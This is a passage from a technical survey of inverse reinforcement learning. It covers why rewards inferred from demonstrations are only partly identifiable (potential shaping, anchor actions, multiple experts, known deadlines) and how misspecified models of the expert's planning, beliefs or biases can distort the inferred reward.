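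A recovered reward can contain a serious error even when the distance is small, because the distance is an average. Suppose the standard form of the true reward is 1 on half of 1,000 equally weighted transitions and −1 on the rest, and the recovered reward has the wrong sign on just one. The distance is only 0.03, but if an agent can repeat that transition indefinitely, it may do nothing else. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward an agent can lose at a given distance, but the bound is weak when the agent spends most of its time on transitions that were rare in the comparison.

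### Inspecting what the reward responds to

Another test is to vary a reward's inputs and see when its output changes. This needs no true reward and can catch errors before a new policy is trained. For example, Żołna and colleagues studied a discriminator that recognised demonstrations by where irrelevant blocks started. The output of a discriminator like that would change if someone moved those blocks. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight the inputs that most affect a network's output. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the training environment.

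They also found that the methods often highlighted changes in reward that were irrelevant to behaviour. Shaping is one source of such changes. The cart's driving bonus and the corridor penalty came from the same recordings, but someone inspecting the bonus would conclude that the expert likes driving, and someone inspecting the penalty would conclude that the expert wants to leave. Comparing the rewards of complete routes with the same start and end helps, because the shaping terms cancel. Inspection can also miss that a reward is tied to something that accompanied the real goal in every recording. If the goal in a maze is always next to a green lamp, a reward for being near the lamp looks sensible, but it will favour the wrong place if the lamp is moved away from the goal.

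## What behaviour can determine when the expert model is right

Suppose we have unlimited recordings of an expert that is exactly soft-optimal with an entropy weight of 1, and we know the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's discount factor. We can then work out the expert's policy exactly, but we still have a good deal of doubt about its reward, and that doubt can't come from scarce data or poor training.

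### What the policy reveals

For a soft-optimal expert, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $V(s)$ cancels when we compare two actions:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

The policy determines only the differences between action values within each state. Each action value is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and behaviour doesn't determine how much of that sum comes from each.

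Potential shaping adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$ to the reward for some function $h$ of the state, which changes the split but not the behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that the soft-optimal policy stays the same. Put $V - h$ in place of $V$ in the first soft Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') - h(s')] = Q(s,a) - h(s)$$

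Every action value in state $s$ falls by $h(s)$. The log-sum-exp of those values also falls by $h(s)$, so the second equation holds too. The policy depends only on $Q - V$, where $h(s)$ cancels.

No other change to the reward has this property. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value function:

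$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Setting $v$ to zero gives $\log \pi$, the trivial reward that always fits. Every other reward that fits is $\log \pi$ plus a shaping term with $h = -v$.

Counting free parameters gives the same answer. With 100 states and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers, but the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. The other 100 are the values $v(s)$, which we can choose freely.

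### Two states and three rewards

In an example with two states, L and R, two actions, stay and move, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the expert gets a reward of 1 for either action in R and 0 for either action in L. Shaping this reward with $h(L) = 0$ and $h(R) = 10$ raises the reward for moving from L to R to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. For staying in R, shaping adds 9 and subtracts 10, which reduces the reward from 1 to 0. For moving from R to L, it subtracts 10, leaving a reward of −9.

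The table compares these two rewards with $\log \pi$. The last two columns give a soft-optimal agent's chance of leaving L at each step, first with the original controls and then with the effects of the two actions swapped.

| Reward | Stay in L | Move in L | Stay in R | Move in R | Leaves L | Leaves L after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 71% | 71% |
| Shaped | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 71% | Almost never |
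| $\log \pi$ | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 71% | 29% |

With the original controls, an optimal agent goes to R and stays there under all three rewards. After the swap, the move command leaves the agent where it is, and the stay command takes it to the other state. Under the true reward, an optimal agent still goes to R. Under the shaped reward, the agent receives 9 each time it uses the move command in L, so an optimal agent remains there for ever and collects a total of 90. A soft-optimal agent would leave about once in 27 million steps.

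The error arises because the shaped reward attaches the 9 to a command. If it gave 9 for arriving in R from L, whichever command the agent used, the agent would still go to R after the swap. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping based on the actual next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Cao and colleagues explain that rewards written in terms of state and action average over the next state, which ties them to the old transitions. Recording the next state does not solve the problem, because the move command always takes the agent from L to R in the original environment. The recordings therefore can't show whether the expert likes the command or arriving in R.

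### Predictions on which all the rewards agree

As long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same, the shaping terms cancel along any path except at its start. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, $-h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. For an agent that starts in R, staying there for ever is worth 10 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped reward. Moving to L and staying there is worth 1 under the true reward and −9 under the shaped reward, so staying in R is better by 9 under both.

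All the rewards also imply the same behaviour if the expert loses some of its actions, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If a soft-optimal agent could no longer leave R, it would leave L 61% of the time instead of 71%, because it would no longer have a choice in R, or the entropy that comes with one. All three rewards in the table give 61%. They would also imply the same behaviour if we added a known amount to the reward for some action, since two rewards that differ by a shaping term still differ by that term after we add the same amount to both.

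The agreement ends when the discount factor or the transitions change. If its discount factor dropped to 0.5, the expert would leave L 62% of the time under the true reward, 99% under the shaped reward and 71% under $\log \pi$.

The rewards also rank the states differently. The soft value of R is 1 higher than that of L under the true reward, 9 lower under the shaped one, and equal under $\log \pi$. So even if we know the policy perfectly and see the expert go to R repeatedly, we can't tell whether it would rather have started there. If we want to learn what the expert values, this is a more serious problem than a failed prediction about swapped controls.

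Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward which reproduces drivers' current routes may not support predictions about tolls or road closures. This is consistent with the results above, which apply to removing an action, as a closure does, or subtracting from a reward, as a toll does, only if everything else stays the same. A real closure pushes traffic onto other roads and changes travel times there. A toll is a known change only if we know how much reward a driver attaches to a unit of money, and we can't infer that from routes recorded without any variation in price.

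### Why mistakes are informative

A fully optimal expert would always go to R and stay there. A reward of 1 in R explains this, but so does a reward of 1,000 or 0.001, or the same reward everywhere. Cao and colleagues add that giving the expert's chosen action in each state any positive reward, and every other action zero, would also explain it.

Researchers often use the constant reward to argue that IRL is ill-posed. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this fails for soft-optimal experts, who would choose at random under a constant reward. The expert in the two-state example instead favours going to R by odds of about 2.5 to 1, and how often it moves in the wrong direction shows how strong its preference is.

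Even then, we learn the strength of the expert's preferences only relative to the expert's randomness, so a careless expert with strong preferences can behave exactly like a careful one with weak preferences. Doubling both the reward and the entropy weight leaves the policy unchanged, so van der Laan and colleagues set the weight to 1 and measure rewards in units of that weight.

### Fixing the reward of one action

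We need information from outside the recordings to pick out a single reward. Econometricians usually assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. The other rewards then follow from linear equations, as they did for the cart when we assumed we knew the reward for waiting.

In the two-state example, we recover the true reward if we know that staying is worth 0 in L and 1 in R. An analyst without this knowledge might reasonably assume that doing nothing earns no reward, and set the reward for staying to zero in both states. The recovered rewards for stay and move are then 0 and 9 in L, and 0 and −9 in R, which is the shaped reward from the table. The analyst's assumption has moved all the value of being in R into the reward for moving there.

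Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is fair if the goal is only to fit the expert's behaviour or predict the effect of removing an action. But predictions of behaviour under new transitions treat the anchor as a claim about the expert, and they can be badly wrong if that claim is false.

Rust's 1987 study of when a manager replaced bus engines is the classic application of dynamic discrete choice. As van der Laan and colleagues describe it, the model estimates the cost of replacing an engine after setting another reward to zero.

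### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL instead assumes that the reward depends on the state alone, so the expert can't care about effort or prices. In the two-state example, this assumption rules out both the shaped reward and $\log \pi$, and leaves only the true reward, up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues show that recordings can sometimes refute this assumption. If actions have no rewards of their own, the log-odds of moving in L and of staying in R must both equal $0.9\,(V(R) - V(L))$. An expert who leaves L 71% of the time but stays in R 90% of the time therefore can't have a state-only reward. The recordings of the cart in the corridor couldn't test the assumption this way, because the cart had a choice in only one state.

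Passing the test proves little, because an expert whose true rewards were 0 and 9 in L, and 0 and −9 in R, would pass it perfectly.

### A second expert

We can avoid assumptions about the form of the reward if we observe two experts who share it but differ in their environments or discount factors. Cao and colleagues proved that this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the two situations differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple way to understand this condition. A wrong reward fits both experts' behaviour only if its difference from the true reward is a shaping term in both environments, possibly with different potentials.

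Suppose one expert in the two-state example has a discount factor of 0.9 and another has 0.5. Their log-odds of going from L to R are 0.9 and 0.5. Each figure is the sum of two parts, the immediate appeal of the move command over the stay command and the discount factor times the value gap $V(R) - V(L)$. The example is symmetrical, so the gap is the same for both experts and we can solve for it:

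$$V(R) - V(L) = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{0.9 - 0.5} = 1$$

The numerator is the difference in log-odds, and the denominator is the difference in discount factors. With a gap of 1, the discounted future accounts for all of the log-odds. The move command therefore has no reward of its own, and we have recovered the true reward.

The calculation becomes sensitive to small errors when the experts' discount factors are close. If these were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds would change the estimated gap from 1 to 0 or 2. At 2, we would conclude that the expert dislikes the move command. Cao and colleagues give the same warning for larger problems.

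Their condition is hard to check directly, so *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows, $[\,I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a\,]$, for each action $a$, where $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the transition probability matrices in the two environments and $I$ is the identity matrix. The experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. In the two-state example with original and swapped controls, the rank is 3, so those two environments are enough.

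The test is easy to pass in some simple settings. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and every one had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward on a 100-square grid using two environments, one where 40% of moves went in a random direction and one where 20% did. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the rank look sufficient when it isn't, so they also give a stricter test with a safety margin.

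If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition for recovering the reward is the same as the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert. Observing a second expert with a different discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

Finding two experts with the same reward is the hard part in practice. People who differ in patience probably differ in other ways too, and van der Laan and colleagues note that identifying a discount factor from choices requires further assumptions or data. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as its environment changes. This seems more realistic, but the expert's reward must stay the same over time.

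### What no action affects

Some parts of a reward never show up in behaviour. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A liking for sunshine adds the same amount to the value of everything the agent might do, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues proved that we can't identify the reward from any number of experts when the state has a variable like this, even if each expert lives in a different climate.

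Kim and colleagues give an extreme case in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. If the reward depends only on the state, the agent chooses its actions at random, no matter how much it prefers one state to another.

Even without identifying the reward, we may be able to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with the observed experts gives the right policy there if and only if watching another expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a windy grid with 400 states, they never identified the reward, but after watching four experts under different wind patterns, they could predict the best policy under a new one.

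They found the same in a model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly. The matrix for two levels of volatility had rank 552, below the required 799, but the predictions still held at a third level more than ten times as high. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly. The simulated reward did have this form, but an analyst studying a real firm would have to justify the choice of features.

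### A known deadline

A single expert's behaviour can be enough to determine the reward if the expert knows when the task will end. Only the immediate reward matters on the last step, so the expert's final choices separate that reward from the value of future states. In the two-state example, the expert chooses between the commands at random on the last step, which shows that the immediate reward doesn't depend on the command. One step earlier, the log-odds of moving from L to R are 0.9, so being in R for the last step must be worth 1 more than being in L. These two steps are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. An expert with the shaped reward would be distinguishable on the last step because it would move out of L more than 99.9% of the time.

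Kim and colleagues worked out when this succeeds in deterministic environments where the agent can get from any state and action to any other. If the reward doesn't change over time, a long enough task identifies it if and only if the lengths of all the loops have no common factor greater than 1. One place where the agent can stay put is enough, because it creates a loop of length 1, so a neuroscientist inferring what a mouse values in a maze can meet the condition by letting the mouse stand still.

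Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments with a known final reward, provided the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The reward must also stay constant over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the case where the reward can change at each step. The ambiguity then returns, because a number can be chosen freely for every state at every step before the end. That paper uses sparsity and low-rank assumptions to choose among the possible rewards.

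### How much more data helps

Limited recordings also cause statistical error. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs halve the error. It also proves that no method can do much better in deterministic environments when the model is correct.

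The error measure counts changes in the weights according to how strongly they affect the fit. A change that only shapes the reward doesn't affect the fit, so it adds nothing to the error. The fast rate therefore describes how quickly we learn which class of rewards is right, and more recordings never help us choose within that class.

There are two sensible responses to this. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines one standard reward in each class by least squares, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action. This gives the estimate a definite target, but the choice is a convention and doesn't bring the target any closer to the expert's true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues instead estimate quantities that are the same for every reward in the class, such as the difference in value between two policies. Their confidence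 intervals are valid even when flexible machine-learning models estimate the policy and transitions, provided those estimates improve fast enough with more data. The second approach seems preferable whenever such quantities can answer the question, because they don't depend on which reward in the class is true.

### The same limits in econometrics

According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that reward shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice, and that an anchor action removes it. Cao and colleagues published the corresponding result for entropy-regularised IRL in 2021.

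Researchers in the two fields wanted rewards for different purposes, which may explain the delay. Rawat and Rust describe IRL as mainly concerned with training agents from demonstrations, whereas economists mostly wanted to predict the effects of new policies. Cao and colleagues connect this aim to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a rule estimated under one government policy may fail under the next.

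The results carry over because the two models are mathematically the same. Economists represent reasons hidden from the analyst as random shocks to each action's reward. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the agent has the same action values and policy as a soft-optimal agent with an entropy weight of 1. Even unlimited data therefore can't show whether an expert chose partly at random or for hidden reasons.

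## When the expert does not choose as the model assumes

Even when the expert is exactly soft-optimal, unlimited recordings of its behaviour leave considerable doubt about the reward. Real experts also put off unpleasant tasks, misjudge risks and repeat the same mistake for years. An analyst who allows for this must infer both what the expert wants and how the expert turns wants into actions from the actions alone.

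### A reward and a way of planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the second unknown a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the expert's skill, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To simplify the argument, they assume that $\pi$ is deterministic and that the analyst already knows it completely, including what the expert would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help.

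Any reward can then explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$. Three explanations are especially simple:

- The expert has no preferences and follows a fixed rule. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
- The expert wants to do exactly what it does. The reward is 1 for the action that $\pi$ chooses in each state and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
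- The expert wants the opposite of what it does. The reward is −1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged. If a person has reward $R$ and plans with $p$, someone with reward $-R$ who negates it before planning with $p$ would act identically. A cart that heads for the dock may have a reward that penalises the corridor and a planner that maximises reward, or a reward that favours the corridor and a planner that minimises it. Observing the cart in a second environment can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but not this one, because both explanations predict the same behaviour there too.

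Acting on the wrong explanation can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy an assistant follows on the expert's behalf, there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake. Since every reward fits the behaviour, the analyst can't rule that reward out.

### Why simplicity does not help

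Most people would reject the perverse cart as a contrived explanation. The formal version of that instinct is Occam's razor, which prefers the explanation with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Their argument that it fails has four steps:

1. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so a few extra instructions turn a program for any explanation into a program for $\pi$. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$.
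2. A few instructions are also enough to build each of the three explanations above from $\pi$, so none of them is much longer than that program.
3. All three are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more instructions, so the true explanation and its reversal are about equally simple.

Two explanations that are "about equally" simple can still differ greatly in probability, because a typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If the reversal took 20 more bits than the true explanation, the prior would favour the true one by about a million to one. The prior might therefore get the sign of the reward right. But it would still favour one of the three simple explanations over the true one if the true one were more than a few bits longer.

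Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic description of the expert's wants and errors is much longer than the shortest description that fits the behaviour. A realistic planner has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are mistakes, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which answer was rational. This suggests that the division into wants and errors contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

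If the brain does contain something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may use them. The true explanation would then be roughly as simple as the simplest alternatives, so simplicity would no longer count against it but still wouldn't identify the reward.

The result also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the true explanation as a single symbol, but the designer would have to know that explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the basic operations in the proof to have short programs. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length still doesn't favour the true explanation. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't either, because the fixed rule has the simplest reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because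 the other two explanations have very simple planners.

### What the analyst has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. Everyone who uses IRL already makes one, such as soft-optimality. Recordings can't refute soft-optimality unless we also restrict the reward, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the trivial reward $\log \pi$, which is the softmax version of assuming that the expert wants to do exactly what it does.

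People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tested this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They showed people the routes that imaginary agents took to get food and asked what the agents preferred. Both the participants and the study's computer models inferred that some routes resulted from temptation or false beliefs, instead of assuming that every choice showed what the agent preferred.

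Evidence beyond behaviour can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Her call fits two exactly opposite rewards equally well. She may want the money and be judging by the probabilities of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

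If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and neurons aren't labelled. If Alice is human, it is more natural to watch what she does when she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually answer the question in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people plan.

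Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that an analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano argues that this is still hard because, to do better than the person, a system must know which of the person's actions are mistakes.

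Treating mistakes as random noise does not work when the expert keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a chess player falls into the same trap in 90 of 100 games. A softmax model gives the losing move a value 2.2 higher than the alternative, and recording more games only makes the analyst more confident of this. Improving the model's predictions doesn't solve the problem either, since a perfect predictor could be a detailed simulation of the player with no separate part for her goals. The problem matters less to someone who only wants a program that plays as well as she does, because the program can copy her mistakes too.

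### How far the inferred reward can go wrong

All of this concerns an analyst who knows nothing about the planner, but usually we have a roughly correct model of the expert. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the three standard models are robust to. They assume unlimited data and use two criteria for the inferred reward. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

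| Model the analyst assumes | Optimal policies are right if the expert | Whole ranking is right if the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes every optimal action and no others | No guarantee, even if the model is correct |
| Softmax over ordinary optimal values | Takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Follows this model with any amount of noise |
| Causal entropy | Meets a condition with no simple description | Follows this model with any entropy weight |

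The softmax over ordinary values is therefore the most robust of the three, at least by the weaker standard, because it allows for many kinds of mistakes as long as the best action remains the most common one. The causal-entropy model behind GAIL is less robust because a soft-optimal agent also values having choices later, so its most frequent action need not be the best one.

In the earlier example of three routes, two of which share their first road, suppose each forked route is worth 0.5 more than the lone route and the expert follows a softmax over ordinary values. The expert takes the shared road 62% of the time and then picks either fork equally often. An analyst who assumes the causal-entropy model attributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ of the shared road's appeal to the choice at the fork. To explain the 62%, the analyst must conclude that each forked route is worth 0.19 less than the lone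 route. The fitted model predicts the expert's behaviour perfectly, but anyone who maximises the inferred reward will take the wrong road.

The analyst must also specify the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that any error in either can change which policies are optimal under the inferred reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that even small errors can have large effects, contrary to what they had expected.

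One of its examples has three states, and we can add numbers to it. A traveller either goes straight to a destination, for a reward of 0, or detours through a town, for a reward of $a$ on the way in and $b$ on the way out. For a soft-optimal traveller with discount factor $\gamma$, the log-odds of the detour are $a + \gamma b$. Suppose the true rewards are $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, and the true discount factor is 0.90. The log-odds are then 0.45, so the traveller makes the detour 61% of the time.

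An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will accept any rewards with $a + 0.91b = 0.45$. If the algorithm returns $b = 1$ and $a = -0.46$, the error matters little, because the detour is worth 0.44 at the true discount factor. But $b = 100$ and $a = -90.55$ fit equally well, and they make the detour worth −0.55 at the true discount factor, so the traveller should avoid it. A large enough $b$ reverses the conclusion however small the error in the discount factor.

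Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing happens in every environment where actions have any effect. They measure errors with the STARC distance, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, the distance between an informative reward and one that ranks all policies equally. A small error in the observed policy can be even worse, because an expert who picks A 50.5% of the time looks almost the same as one who picks it 49.5% of the time, although their preferences are opposite.

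These results describe worst cases. The traveller's inferred reward was badly wrong only because it contained two huge numbers that almost cancelled, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards would have avoided them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may weaken some of their results, provided the true reward is still allowed. The theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't establish how large the error usually is.

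### Beliefs and values

The transition probabilities in an IRL model describe what the expert expects to happen, which may differ from what does happen. An expert who avoids a door may be avoiding the room behind it, or may think the door is locked.

Suppose walking past the door has a value of 0, entering the room has a value of $v$, and finding the door locked has a value of −2 because of the wasted effort. An expert who thinks the door is open with probability $q$ values trying it at $qv - 2(1-q)$. If a soft-optimal expert tries the door 18% of the time, this value must be −1.5. The expert may know that the door is open and dislike the room, with $v = -1.5$. But the expert would try the door equally often if they thought it had only a 10% chance of being open and strongly wanted to be inside, with $v = 3$.

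An experiment could distinguish the two experts by telling both that the door is open. The one who dislikes the room would still try the door 18% of the time, while the other would now try it 95% of the time. Recordings made before the announcement can't distinguish them, however many there are.

Misjudging what the expert believes can even reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show this with a grid whose floor either is slippery or has good grip. On the slippery floor, an attempt to move right goes straight right or along one of the two rightward diagonals, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of these three movements, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an expert who believes the floor is slippery acts identically under either. On a floor with good grip, where the move always goes straight right, the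 first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that the expert's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly make the same assumption. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that inference can also fail catastrophically when the analyst is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. For example, someone who has never noticed the side entrance will appear to dislike it.

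When the reward is known, we can instead infer the expert's beliefs. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong did this for professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025). A server chooses a direction for each serve, and the study assumes a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust explain that this assumption, with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, makes it possible to infer how players think each direction affects their chance of winning.

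Anderson and colleagues found that many top players could win more of their service games by choosing directions differently, and they attribute this to distorted beliefs. Standard IRL with the true winning probabilities would have to attribute the same serves to a preference for certain directions, which seems much less plausible in a professional. But the conclusion depends on the assumed reward being right. A player protecting a sore shoulder, or saving a surprise for a later game, would look the same as one with distorted beliefs.

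### Experiments with biased choosers

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested how much a wrong model of the expert harms reward inference in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). They simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, by changing the Bellman equation that the agents used to plan. Treating these agents as merely noisy led to large errors, and sometimes it was better to ignore the behaviour and keep the initial guess about the reward. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the errors in this study shrank as the model of the bias improved, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

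Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a rational one, if the analyst models the bias correctly. Suppose the left path gives a total reward of 5 and the right path gives 3 immediately, but we don't know whether the left path's reward comes immediately or later. A patient expert goes left in either case, so we learn nothing about the timing from that choice. An expert who looks only one step ahead goes left if the reward there is immediate and right if it comes later, so if we know the expert is short-sighted, we can infer the timing from the choice. An analyst who didn't know the totals and assumed the expert was patient would wrongly conclude from a right turn that the right path was worth more.

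Modelling a bias correctly requires knowing which bias it is. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner (how an agent turns rewards into actions) from data by training a neural network to imitate it. They had to assume either that the true reward was known on some tasks or that the agent was close to optimal. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that data alone can't separate the planner from the reward.

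Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained. This loss was partly an engineering problem, so better networks may reduce it, but they wouldn't remove the need for one of the two assumptions.

### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from several imperfect demonstrators without specifying how they go wrong. The method requires only a declared limit on how much reward each one loses compared with the best policy. For each demonstrator, it finds all the rewards under which the loss stays within the limit, then keeps only the rewards common to all demonstrators.

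For example, two people repeatedly choose between A and B, whose rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. The first picks A 40% of the time and is known to lose at most 0.3 per choice on average. The second picks A 95% of the time and is known to lose at most 0.02. The first person's choices are consistent with A being better by up to 0.5 or B by up to 0.75, and the second person's with A being better by up to 0.4 or B by only about 0.02. Since both limits must hold, B can be better by at most about 0.02. But a softmax model fitted to 1,000 choices from the first person and 100 from the second would give B the higher reward, because B accounts for 605 of the 1,100 choices.

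Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set is accurate if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal occupancy measure and their declared limits are small. They also prove that the set is accurate even without a near-optimal demonstrator if every badly wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator over the declared limit. One standard alternative sets each demonstrator's noise level in advance from the declared limit, and another learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. Both can keep a fixed error even when the new method's error bound is arbitrarily small. Tests on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models were consistent with the theory.

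The method depends on the declared limits, which are normative assumptions. If A were better by 0.5, the second person would lose 0.025 per choice, and a declared limit of 0.02 would wrongly exclude the true reward. A reward that treats all actions equally also passes every test, because no choice loses anything under it. The method therefore needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

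### Faithful copies of mistakes

GAIL can imitate an expert without modelling why the expert acts that way. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure earns exactly as much as the expert under the true reward, however badly the expert pursues it, so the learner can't do better. If a driver brakes too late at a certain junction one time in ten, a perfect copy also brakes too late there one time in ten. Syed and Schapire's learner did better than a poor expert in a driving simulator, but only because the designers had specified which features were bad.

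This matters most when the demonstrators are human. Orsini and colleagues found that the best settings for adversarial imitation changed when the demonstrations came from people, and Skalse and Abate cite that study as evidence that human behaviour differs measurably from the standard models. Tuning GAIL to match people more closely makes it better at copying everything they do, including their habits and errors.

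The end points of GAIL also resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations. With $\lambda = 0$, ideal training produces a policy that reproduces the expert's behaviour and a reward that is constant on everything the expert does. This resembles the explanation in which the expert has no preferences and follows a fixed rule. Using the logarithm of that policy as the reward resembles the explanation in which the expert wants to do exactly what it does. AIRL and its relatives give a reward under which a soft-optimal agent would behave like the expert, but this is the expert's own reward only if the expert is soft-optimal and the method's other assumptions hold. All of these accounts can match the demonstrations perfectly, so a close match does not favour any one of them.

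An expert and its copy can behave differently once the expert learns something new. Suppose GAIL perfectly copies an expert who wants to be in a room but thinks the door is probably locked. Both try the door 18% of the time. After someone tells them it is unlocked, the expert tries it 95% of the time, while the copy stays at 18% because it has no belief to correct.
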